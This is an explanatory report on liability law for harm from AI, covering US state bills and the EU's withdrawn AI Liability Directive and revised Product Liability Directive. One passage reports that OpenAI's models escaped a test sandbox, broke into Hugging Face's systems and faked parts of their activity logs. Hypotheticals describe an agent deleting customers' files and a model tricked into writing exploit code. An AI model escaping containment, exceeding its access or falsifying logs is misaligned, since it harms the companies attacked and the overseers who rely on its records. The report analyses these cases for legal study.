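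The argument addresses a weakness in negligence law, but whether it holds depends on what a company must do to qualify for the protection, and two bills set very different conditions.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 with the backing of the nonprofit Fathom, would have had the Attorney General approve independent organisations to set safety standards and certify AI systems that met them. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for personal injury or property damage. Gillian Hadfield, one of the scientists' co-authors, had long advocated a similar system of "regulatory markets", in which governments oversee competing private regulators.

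The bill's supporters could argue that specialist certifiers would update their standards faster than a legislature and understand the technology better than a jury. However, certifiers might have competed for customers by being lenient. The state could have withdrawn approval from a bad certifier, but perhaps only after a disaster had exposed the problem, and the victims of that disaster would have faced a stronger defence in court. The Senate did not pass the bill in 2025.

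Illinois's SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have required much less of developers and given them much more protection from liability. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. They had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

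In return, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its tests. The developer would have written the protocol itself, and the bill required no outside audit. Read literally, the bill would have let a developer abandon its protocol after the release and keep its immunity. A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to follow European Union safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

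The protection would have begun once the harm became catastrophic. If a careless developer's model helped someone make a weapon, the victims could have sued for negligence if it seriously injured 99 people, but would have had to prove recklessness if it seriously injured 100 and the developer had met the bill's conditions. The largest developers could also pay in full for a disaster that reached the $1 billion threshold, so the bill would have removed liability where it could still deter them and compensate victims.

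OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called the bill "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said intent or recklessness was an unusually low standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

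Anthropic preferred a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required safety and child protection plans and made developers liable when their models injured children or caused them severe emotional distress. SB 3444 never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, after extending its deadline several times. Within weeks the legislature passed SB 315 with the support of both companies.

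A safe harbour with independent testing and demanding standards would be easier to defend, but it would still leave victims without compensation unless someone else paid them. Haykel discusses a no-fault fund that could fill this gap by paying victims quickly without deciding who was to blame, but SB 3444 did not include one.

### The strict liability bills

Munis reported that Weil had meanwhile worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. Rhode Island's bill, introduced in 2025, would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the AI system. The rule would have applied when the system did something for which a human would have been liable. The bill did not pass that year, but model state bills revived the idea in July 2026.

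Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act adopted any part of this approach. Wiener had failed to enact even a reasonable-care standard in 2024, and New York's governor used amendments to remove much of the RAISE Act after it had passed. A transparency law was easier to agree on because the largest developers already published safety plans.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

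Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic damage, and the break-in had caused none of these. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer to get around monitoring. Outside such tests, a developer must report this deception if it materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, and an outside investigation cited by Mission Local found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The state could arguably have required a report if it also found that catastrophic risk had increased.

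On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or reading confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These changes would address harm before release, one of the points the scientists had left open, but would not give victims any new right to compensation.

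The request may also have served OpenAI's commercial interests. The technology executive Darren Kimura told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller competitors might struggle with costs that a company of OpenAI's size could absorb. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A rule that applied to everyone would stop rivals from gaining an advantage by skipping such safeguards.

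On 18 September, Newsom responded to the growing alarm by ordering state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). LAist's article of the same title (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before. The order did not amend SB 53, which only the legislature could do. In December, California lawmakers proposed placing independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models (PYMNTS, 2026, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*).

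## The EU's AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022 and withdrawn in 2025

On 28 September 2022, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm caused by AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about certain AI systems, and made it easier to prove that a company's carelessness had led an AI system to do something harmful. It needed approval from the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments meet. Many governments found the proposal too complicated or saw no need for it, and the Commission withdrew it in October 2025, before Parliament had voted.

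### The gap it was meant to fill

The European Commission wanted its *AI Liability Directive* (2022) to help businesses as well as victims. In the directive's introductory notes, it cited a 2020 survey in which 43% of companies that planned to use AI, but had not yet started, named liability as an external obstacle. Several governments were considering their own AI liability rules, so a company selling across the EU might have had to deal with 27 different sets. The Commission estimated that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025.

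The main difficulty for victims was proving fault and causation. If an AI system is opaque, the victim may be unable to find out who made the mistake or how it affected what the system did.

The Commission planned three laws that would work together. The AI Act, which it had proposed in 2021, sets safety requirements but does not provide for compensation. A revised Product Liability Directive, proposed on the same day as the AI Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if they were careful. The AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to prove, without creating any new right to compensation.

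The European Commission's *Commission services analysis of the links* (2024), a staff paper for the member states, gives the example of a street-cleaning robot that hits a pushchair and injures a child. The parents could sue the manufacturer under the product liability rules. They could also sue anyone at fault, such as the cleaning company, and the AI Liability Directive would have helped them prove fault. If the robot damaged a car owned by a company, its owner could bring only a fault-based claim, because the product liability rules protect only individuals. Those rules also leave out discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses, for which many victims can claim under national law.

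### Court-ordered evidence

The AI Act requires companies to keep detailed records about "high-risk" AI systems but gives injured people no right to see those records. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, price life insurance or help keep water and electricity supplies safe.

Article 3 would have let a victim ask a court to order the disclosure of such records, even before suing. The victim would first have had to ask the company and be refused, then give the court enough facts to make a claim plausible. The court could have ordered only necessary and proportionate disclosure, and would have had to protect trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed the order during a lawsuit, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the duty in question, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

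This directly addressed the problem that the developer usually holds the evidence. It also gave companies a reason to keep good records, since a careful developer could use them in its defence.

### The presumption about cause

A typical claim over AI involves a chain of events. Someone is careless, the AI system then produces a harmful output or fails to produce a useful one, and this causes damage. Article 4 dealt with the link between the carelessness and the output, which is hard to prove when nobody can explain how the system works. The court would have presumed that link unless the defendant disproved it. The claimant still had to establish that:

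- they had suffered damage for which national law allows compensation;
- the defendant was at fault, because it had breached a duty directly intended to prevent that kind of damage;
- the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output;
- the output had caused the damage.

Fault was the hardest of these to prove, although a court could have presumed it if the defendant had disobeyed a disclosure order. Failing to register a system with the authorities would not have been enough, because registration does not directly prevent injuries. In a claim against the developer of a high-risk system, the only breaches that would have counted were those of the AI Act's requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and the correction of known problems.

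Article 4 also limited the presumption. For a high-risk system, it did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For any other system, it applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

The Commission had considered strict liability with compulsory insurance. Citizens, consumer organisations and academics who answered its consultation strongly supported this, but most businesses called strict liability disproportionate. The Commission chose milder rules and promised to reconsider both strict liability and insurance later. That review would have come five years after the deadline for governments to put the directive into national law, or about seven years after the directive took effect.

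### One claim with and without the directive

Suppose a life insurer lets an AI system set its premiums. The developer's training data wrongly recorded many people of one ethnic origin as smokers, so a woman from that group pays €600 a year too much, or €12,000 over 20 years. She cannot use the product liability rules because her loss is purely financial, so she sues the developer for negligence.

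| What she has to establish | Without the directive | With the directive |
|---|---|---|
| The developer was at fault | She must prove it, perhaps without seeing the training records before she sues | She must prove it, but can ask for the records first; the court presumes fault if the developer disobeys an order during the lawsuit |
| The faulty data raised her premium | She must prove it | The court presumes it if it is reasonably likely, unless the developer disproves it |
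| The high premium caused her loss | She must prove it | She must prove it |
| The size of the loss | She must prove it | She must prove it |

The directive would have helped her most before she sued. In Lithuania, for example, a court can order disclosure only after a claimant has sued, so she would have to risk the cost of a lawsuit before knowing whether the data were faulty. Under the directive, she could have seen the data first. The developer could then have tried to rebut the presumption by correcting the data, retraining the system and showing that the retrained system still quoted her the same premium.

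But she might have lost the presumption by getting the records, because the developer could have argued that she now had enough evidence to hire an expert and prove the link herself. Austria asked the Commission whether disclosure would have this effect. An expert might charge more than €12,000, though a consumer organisation could have sued on behalf of everyone the system had overcharged. Czechia pointed out that EU law already shifts the burden of proof in some discrimination cases, and asked how the directive would work alongside those rules.

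The directive would not have helped her claim at all if the system had only recommended a premium and an employee had considered the recommendation before setting the price. The Commission reasoned that a court can trace such damage to a human decision in the usual way. In *The European AI Liability Directives*, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2022) warned that companies could avoid the rules by having staff rubber-stamp the system's recommendations.

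### General-purpose models and catastrophic harm

The exclusion for human decisions would have mattered even more in a catastrophe. In the earlier example of an attack on a power grid, a criminal acted on commands the model supplied, so the directive would probably not have helped the grid operator. For the same reason, it would probably not have helped the victims of a terrorist who followed a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon.

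The directive would have covered an AI agent that attacked the grid by itself. The grid operator could have sued the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, since the Commission's staff said the presumption applied to anyone whose fault had influenced an AI system. But a general-purpose system counts as high-risk only if its intended use is on the AI Act's list, however capable its underlying model is, so the operator might have had no right to the developer's test records under Article 3. France complained that the proposal left out companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for dangers such as major accidents and disruption of critical services.

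Those companies have to test their models for systemic risks and reduce the risks they find. If a developer skipped the tests, a victim would want to use that breach to prove fault. But the presumption required a duty "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred", and the Commission's staff doubted that these duties qualified. The European Commission's *Commission services considerations on possible substantive amendments* (2024) described them as safeguarding "societal interests rather than addressing individual harm" and left the matter for the negotiators. The EU's main rules on catastrophic AI risk might therefore have been of little use to the victims of a catastrophe. Victims could still have relied on the ordinary duty to take reasonable care under national law. They would probably have done the same after an accident in testing, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose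 models begin when a company puts the model on the market.

The directive would have had some advantages in a large disaster. Businesses could have used it, and so could insurers that had paid their customers' losses. It covered purely financial harm wherever national law did, so factories that lost power might have recovered lost income in some countries. Victims could also have sued as a group. But the directive would not have required developers to carry insurance, so it would not have solved the judgment-proof problem, in which a developer owes more in damages than it can pay.

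Two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Commission wrote that it was leaving strict liability until later because AI products that could endanger the public at large were "not yet widely available on the market".

### Parliament's 2024 impact study

Negotiators put the directive aside until they had finished the AI Act. In July 2024 the Commission circulated a version revised to match the final Act, with few substantive changes. By then Parliament's legal affairs committee had asked for a second opinion on the Commission's analysis, and Parliament's research service gave the job to Hacker.

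*Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (Hacker, September 2024) found that the Commission had considered too few alternatives and had cut short its analysis of the costs and benefits of strict liability. The study still concluded that the EU needed the directive, because the product liability rules covered too few kinds of harm. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* mentions discrimination as one of the gaps.

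Hacker wanted to extend the directive to general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems, which would have fixed some of its weaknesses in dealing with a catastrophe. He also discussed combining fault-based and strict liability. Latvia later cited his study when it suggested strict liability for AI systems that the AI Act bans.

His most ambitious recommendation was to replace the directive with a regulation on liability for all software. Each country writes a directive's goals into its own law, whereas a regulation applies directly and uniformly across the EU. Covering all software would also have spared courts from deciding whether a program counted as AI. However, it would have turned a narrow proposal about evidence into a much larger reform when many governments doubted they needed even the narrow one. Denmark objected that wider liability would press makers of low-risk products to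 pay for safeguards designed for high-risk ones.

### Objections from the member states

The Council of the EU's *Comments from Member States* (2024) collects the views of 14 governments from October of that year. France wanted no further negotiations and noted that most member states had expressed serious reservations in May. It said French courts could already order the production of evidence and presume a causal link. Sweden asked to remove the directive's presumptions because its judges are free to weigh evidence as they see fit. Finland strongly opposed disclosure of evidence before a lawsuit.

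The Netherlands supported the directive's aim of helping victims but thought it would make claims harder to prove in Dutch courts. It gave the example of an AI vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby's chair, either because the software failed to recognise the chair or because the steering broke. To benefit from the directive's presumption, the owner would first have had to prove that the software was responsible, but an ordinary person cannot find that out. The Dutch government proposed a simpler presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the damage.

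Belgium also thought the directive helped victims too little to justify its complexity, and would have preferred to put special rules for AI into the Product Liability Directive. Croatia accepted the presumption, which resembled its own law on dangerous activities. Italy could also accept a presumption, as long as it did not in effect become strict liability.

These positions were too far apart for a few amendments to reconcile. At a meeting on 11 November, France, Italy and Denmark were especially vocal in trying to stop the proposal, according to *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi, 2024).

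### The withdrawal

Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, was responsible for steering the directive through Parliament. He had led the work on Parliament's 2020 resolution calling for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, in July 2024 he worried that the directive would overlap with the new product liability rules but saw enough "loopholes" in those rules to continue. He planned to publish a draft report in June 2025, and the full Parliament was to vote in February 2026.

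On 11 February 2025 the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the directive for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The Commission said it would consider whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Voss called the plan a "strategic mistake".

The announcement followed an AI summit in Paris where the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission but says the directive's prospects were already poor. The governments' comments from the previous autumn support that view. They also support the Commission's stated reason for the withdrawal, though Parliament had barely begun its own work.

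Industry had been pressing for simpler rules. Insurance Europe, the insurers' trade association, argued in *Updated key messages on AILD* that the Commission should withdraw the directive if it added nothing to the AI Act and the product liability rules. Insurers would have had to pay many of the successful claims, but their legal point was reasonable, since many countries already had workable negligence rules.

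Parliament was divided. Social Democrats and the radical left supported the directive, while a Liberal member called it "profoundly unnecessary and even problematic", according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. Some prominent members of Voss's political group also opposed it (Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025)). Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, had shown interest in continuing with it. But in May Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and urged the legal affairs committee to propose its rejection. The European Parliament's official history of the file, *AI liability directive*, dates the formal withdrawal to October 2025.

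### A study in favour of strict liability

In July 2025, between the announcement and the formal withdrawal, Parliament published another study for its legal affairs committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025). Andrea Bertolini, who directs a European research centre on the regulation of robotics and AI, proposed strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. Under that rule, the woman in the insurance example would have known whom to sue and would not have needed to prove anyone's fault.

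Bertolini criticised the withdrawal because it would probably leave each country to develop its own rules. But he wanted a replacement for the original directive, which he thought was worse than no legislation, as MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) reports.

His proposal would have reached further than the directive for most high-risk systems, but not necessarily for the most capable general-purpose models. It used the AI Act's definition of high risk, which depends mainly on what a system is for. A frontier model sold as a general assistant could fall outside that definition and still help someone attack a power grid.

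### Whether the loss mattered

Those who thought the directive's withdrawal did not matter could point to the new product liability rules, which cover software and require no proof of fault. The law firm Reed Smith's commentary *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg* concludes that these rules and ordinary civil law should suffice. Finland had seen no sign that its existing procedures were inadequate for AI cases. Austria did not reject the directive's presumption but expected the directive to bring victims only minimal relief.

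The opposing argument is that product liability leaves out too many victims, including businesses and people who suffer discrimination or purely financial losses. Voss stressed that companies and claimants would still face 27 different liability laws. Existing national procedures also help some victims much more than others, so victims in Austria lost more from the directive's withdrawal than victims in Sweden. A Swedish court can order the disclosure of evidence before a lawsuit if the evidence might otherwise be lost, but Austrian law generally does not allow claimants to gather evidence that early.

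Losing the directive's text mattered little for catastrophic harm, because it would not have covered most misuse by criminals and might not have given victims access to a frontier developer's records. But the withdrawal also ended the promised review of strict liability and compulsory insurance, and left Parliament without a bill it could amend to include Hacker's rules for general-purpose AI. Supporters of stricter liability would have to persuade the Commission to propose a new law or revive the directive, as some urged it to do in autumn 2026.

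## The EU's revised Product Liability Directive and software, 2024–2026

After the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, the EU's only new law on compensation for harm from AI was *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which sets no-fault rules on defective products. It dates from 23 October 2024 and replaces a directive from 1985. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

The directive gives injured people more than any American state law on frontier AI does. They can sue the developer themselves without proving carelessness, and there is no cap on damages. But the directive protects only individuals, excludes most of the financial losses a large cyberattack would cause, and probably does not cover an accident during testing outside Europe.

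### How software and AI became products

Lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the old rules, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* by the Austrian app developer Januschewsky (2026). Article 4(1) of the revised directive settles this by including software in its definition of a product. Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026) gives two everyday examples of harm for which victims often got nothing from the software's maker: an update that leaves a smart thermostat heating non-stop and an app that wipes a photo library.

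The directive's recitals explain how to read its articles and guide courts without binding them. Under recital 13, software is a product whether it is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as an online service, and providers of AI systems are treated as manufacturers. A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers is therefore almost certainly a product under the directive. American courts were still deciding case by case whether such chatbots are products.

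The directive is slightly less certain to cover a bare model that other companies access through a programming interface. The AI Act distinguishes an AI system from the model inside it, and the directive's recital 13 mentions only systems. But a running model is software, and Article 8 of the directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable. If a clinic's supplier builds a medical assistant on a frontier developer's model and a defect in the model injures a patient, the patient could sue both companies.

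Recital 13 also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book or "the mere source code of software". A developer might argue that a chatbot's answer is information, and the victim would reply that the defect lies in the software that produced it. The directive does not resolve this question, which matters most when the answer itself is dangerous, such as bad medical advice or instructions for a weapon. The developer of an agent that breaks into a computer could hardly make the same argument, because the agent has taken an action.

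### The exception for open-source software

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Software that a company gives away may not qualify, because under Article 4(7) supply can be commercial even without payment. Under recital 14, publishing software in an open repository is not commercial in itself, and non-profit organisations normally fall outside the rules. Supplying software in exchange for personal data is commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

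A student who publishes a small model is exempt. A large company that publishes a model's weights is harder to classify, since it may do so to attract customers for its paid services. Januschewsky considered a similar case, a free tool on a company's website, and tentatively concluded that the tool's connection to the business matters more than the fact that it is free. Some open-weight licences also restrict what people may do with a model, whereas recital 14 describes software that anyone can freely use, modify and redistribute.

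Under recital 15, if a company builds an exempt model into a commercial product, a victim can sue the company rather than the original author for the model's defects. But if a criminal downloads an exempt model and uses it directly, the victim can sue only the criminal.

### Who has to pay

Article 8 extends liability beyond the company that made the product to any company that puts its own name on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people, though not for money that the agent loses. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A developer that sells access to its model directly from abroad may have neither, so a victim might win a judgment but struggle to enforce it.

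Distributors are liable only if they fail to name their supplier or a responsible company in the EU within a month of a victim's request. If several companies are liable, Article 12 lets the victim recover the full amount from any of them.

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, becomes a manufacturer too. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a change is substantial under Article 4(18) if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates or increases a danger. SB 1047 would have drawn this line mainly by the computing power and money spent on fine-tuning.

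The first question may leave the developer of an open-weight model worse off for having predicted in its risk assessment that people would remove the safeguards. Removing them might then not count as a "substantial" modification, so responsibility would not pass to the person who did it. A developer that never considered the possibility might avoid this problem, but that oversight would help a victim argue that the original model was defective.

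### Updates and learning after the sale

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence for software that remains within the manufacturer's control. Under Article 4(5), this includes any product the manufacturer can update. The manufacturer is then liable for defects caused by an update, by machine learning after the sale, or by the lack of an update needed for safety.

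A developer that runs its model on its own servers keeps control of it. If people download the model, recital 51 protects a developer that supplied a safety update the owner did not install. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a corrected version, but an attacker would have no reason to use it.

According to Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This is close to what the AI scientists asked for in *Science*, but stricter in one respect, because the scientists limited liability to foreseeable harm. However, the recital is only guidance on how to judge whether a product is defective, so the victim still has to prove a defect under the directive's articles.

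### How a claim works

Article 10(1) requires the claimant to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". The court considers what the public at large can expect, based on factors such as the product's design, how the manufacturer presented it, its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning. A developer cannot make a dangerous model safe by listing every possible failure in its terms of use. But an older model does not become defective merely because a better one has come out.

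This test could bring back some of the questions that strict liability is supposed to avoid. Every AI system makes mistakes, so a court has to decide how many are too many. It will probably look at how well competing systems perform, much as it would in a negligence case.

Once a claimant has sued and presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, Article 9 obliges the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Courts must protect trade secrets, but they can order a company to present technical material in an understandable form, which may require it to compile new documents. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the Belgian government has acknowledged that this goes beyond its existing rules. Unlike the AI Liability Directive, Article 9(7) lets each country set its own rules on access to evidence before a lawsuit.

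Article 10 then provides five rebuttable presumptions.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence that it had to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the damage | The product was defective |
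| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The last of these is the most useful against AI developers. Suppose an AI system that monitors heart patients at home misses a warning sign in a woman who then has a heart attack. Since all such systems miss some signs, one miss is not an obvious malfunction. The developer hands over its test records, but neither side's experts can explain why the model ignored her readings.

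Recital 48 lists machine learning, and the need to explain an AI system's inner workings, as reasons to find proof excessively difficult. The woman does not have to explain how the model works, or how its workings make her case harder. If the records show that the model misses far more warning signs in women of her age than similar systems do, she could argue that a defect is likely. The court would then presume the defect, and the developer would have to disprove it. She might also need the presumption of causation, because an earlier warning might not have prevented the heart attack.

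Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier for claimants there to use. Reed Smith questions whether the proposals are lawful, because Article 3 generally forbids countries from adopting rules stricter or more lenient than the directive's.

The presumption based on safety rules will be weaker at first. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Until then, a claimant cannot accuse a company of breaking them. The presumption may also be harder to use against developers of the most capable general-purpose models. In discussing the AI Liability Directive, the Commission's staff doubted that the duties concerning systemic risk protect individuals. If courts agree, a developer could skip the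 required tests without triggering the presumption.

### Defects that nobody could have found

Article 11 lists the defences, which the defendant has to prove. The most important for frontier AI is the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e). A company is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect.

Under Recital 52, this defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not on what the company knew. A developer that followed its industry's best practices would still be liable if a method the whole industry ignored could have revealed the defect.

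Whether the development risk defence succeeds will depend largely on how a court describes the defect. For example, an AI agent might pass every known test and then, after three months of continuous work, start deleting its customers' files to free up storage. If the defect is this specific behaviour, perhaps no test could have revealed it, but if the defect is the developer's inability to control the agent reliably, researchers have known about that problem for years. Recital 32 supports the broader description. But a court that always adopted it would leave AI developers with almost no development risk defence, even though the directive contains no exception for AI.

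For this defence, Article 11 refers to scientific knowledge at launch or during the period of the manufacturer's control, while recital 52 mentions only the period of control. If courts follow the recital, a developer that still hosts a model cannot use the defence once researchers have learned how to find the defect, even if no one could have found it at launch.

Article 18 allows member states to restrict or abolish this defence. They can keep existing restrictions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland will continue to exclude the defence, according to Reed Smith, and Hungary limits it for medicines that patients take as instructed. Germany keeps the defence, with an existing exception for genetically engineered products.

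A country can also add new restrictions on the defence for specific categories of product. They must be proportionate and serve a public interest, such as public security or public health, and the country may have to wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government could therefore try to abolish the defence for the most capable AI models without waiting for a new EU law. Victims would still have to establish a defect, but a developer could no longer avoid paying by showing that the defect was undiscoverable.

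### Which losses count in a catastrophe

Only natural persons can claim under Article 5, which excludes companies, hospitals and public authorities. A victim does not need to have bought or used the product, so the directive protects bystanders. Article 6 covers three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work;
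- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

Fear and distress after an attack would not be enough for a claim unless the victim had a recognised condition that affected their general health. The directive covers property that people use both at home and at work, but not data they use at work. If an attack destroys a laptop that a teacher uses for both, the teacher can claim for the laptop but not for the work files. Owners who can restore their data free of charge from a backup usually have no loss to claim for. Januschewsky notes that the directive removes the old €500 deduction from property claims, which could matter after an attack that did a little damage to a great many people.

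Recital 24 excludes purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination, unless they accompany damage that the directive covers. In the earlier example of a $600 million attack on a power grid, the grid operator could not claim for its equipment, nor the factories for lost income, but a family could claim for a refrigerator destroyed by a power surge. All of them could still sue for negligence under national law.

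Article 15 bars contracts and national laws from capping what a victim can recover, whereas nuclear liability laws often set a cap. But the directive does not require insurance, so a company may still be unable to pay what it owes (the judgment-proof problem). Article 8(5) lets countries set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.

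The directive does not apply to nuclear accidents covered by international conventions. If an AI agent sabotaged a reactor, residents harmed by radiation would probably have to seek compensation under nuclear liability rules instead.

Victims normally have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the responsible company. This helps people who only later learn that an AI system was involved. But Article 17 ends the right to compensation ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Attackers may still be using copies of an open-weight model after its developer's liability has expired.

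### Harm before a model reaches the market

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. "Putting into service" means the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, before the product has been placed on the market. Under Article 4(10), a company that makes a product for its own use is also a manufacturer. A developer might therefore be liable if it let an unreleased model manage the computer network in its Paris office and the model damaged a neighbour's devices.

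A safety test fits this definition less well. The developer could argue that it was still making the product and had not begun to use it. Recital 26 gives lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples, which suggests ordinary operation rather than testing. If a developer in California ran the test and the model broke into computers in Spain, the developer could also argue that the first use took place outside the EU. The Spanish victims would probably have to prove negligence under national law.

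Under recital 49, a manufacturer should not be liable if it proves that someone else caused the product to leave the manufacturing process against the manufacturer's will. People harmed by a model stolen before its release would therefore probably have no claim under the directive, even if the developer had guarded it badly.

### An AI-assisted attack on a hospital

Suppose that in 2028 a criminal tricks a hosted AI model into finding a flaw in the network software that connects a hospital's equipment and writing a program to exploit it. The attack shuts the hospital for nine days. A monitor's alarm fails and a patient suffers brain damage. The attacker also wipes patients' phones, publishes their medical records and ruins the hospital's scanners. Both the model and the network software went on the market in 2027, in a country that has put the directive into national law.

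| Loss | Can the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The patient's brain damage, including care costs and lost earnings | Yes |
| A patient's diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder | Yes |
| Private photos on patients' phones, with no backup | Yes, for the resulting financial loss |
| Publication of patients' medical records | No, but data protection law may help |
| The hospital's scanners and its own records | No |
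| The hospital's lost income | No |

The hospital would have to sue under its contract with the software supplier, or for negligence. It could use the directive only if it compensated the injured patient and national law then transferred her rights to it. In that case, Article 5(2) would allow it to pursue her claim against the manufacturers. A health insurer that had paid for her treatment could do the same. Neither could recover its own business losses this way.

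Under Article 13(1), a manufacturer owes full compensation even when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, and recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity flaw. This rule is better for the patient than American negligence law, where a defendant can argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. But the patient must still prove a defect, and the attacker's involvement makes that much harder against one defendant than the other.

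The patient's claim against the network software company is fairly strong because, according to recital 32, a security vulnerability can make a product defective. It would be weaker if the company had issued a security update that the hospital never installed. The hospital's carelessness would not count as her own fault, but the company could argue that it had done what was needed to keep the product safe. She might then have to sue the hospital for negligence.

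The AI developer would argue that its model was not defective, since it did what the user asked. Foreseeable use under Article 7 includes some misuse, but the examples in recital 31 are distracted workers and children. Recital 46, on the presumption about obvious malfunctions, refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which does not describe a criminal attack. The patient would therefore need to argue that the public is entitled to expect a widely available model to refuse such requests.

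That argument would be persuasive if the developer had advertised its safeguards and a well-known trick defeated them, especially if competing models refused the same request. It would be much weaker if the attacker had used a method new to researchers. The developer could also point out that hospitals use the same abilities to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

Causation would be disputed too, since a skilled attacker might have carried out the attack without AI. The developer's logs could show how much the model contributed. If they were inconclusive, the patient could ask the court to presume causation because it was excessively difficult to prove. But she would first have to find out which model the attacker had used, and since the directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, she might depend on the police for that information.

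Her claim would be far easier if, instead of an attacker, an AI agent that the hospital used for maintenance had shut down the network. She could point to an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, and recital 32 would count against a developer that argued that the behaviour was unexpected.

### Which countries were ready, and which products stay under the old rules

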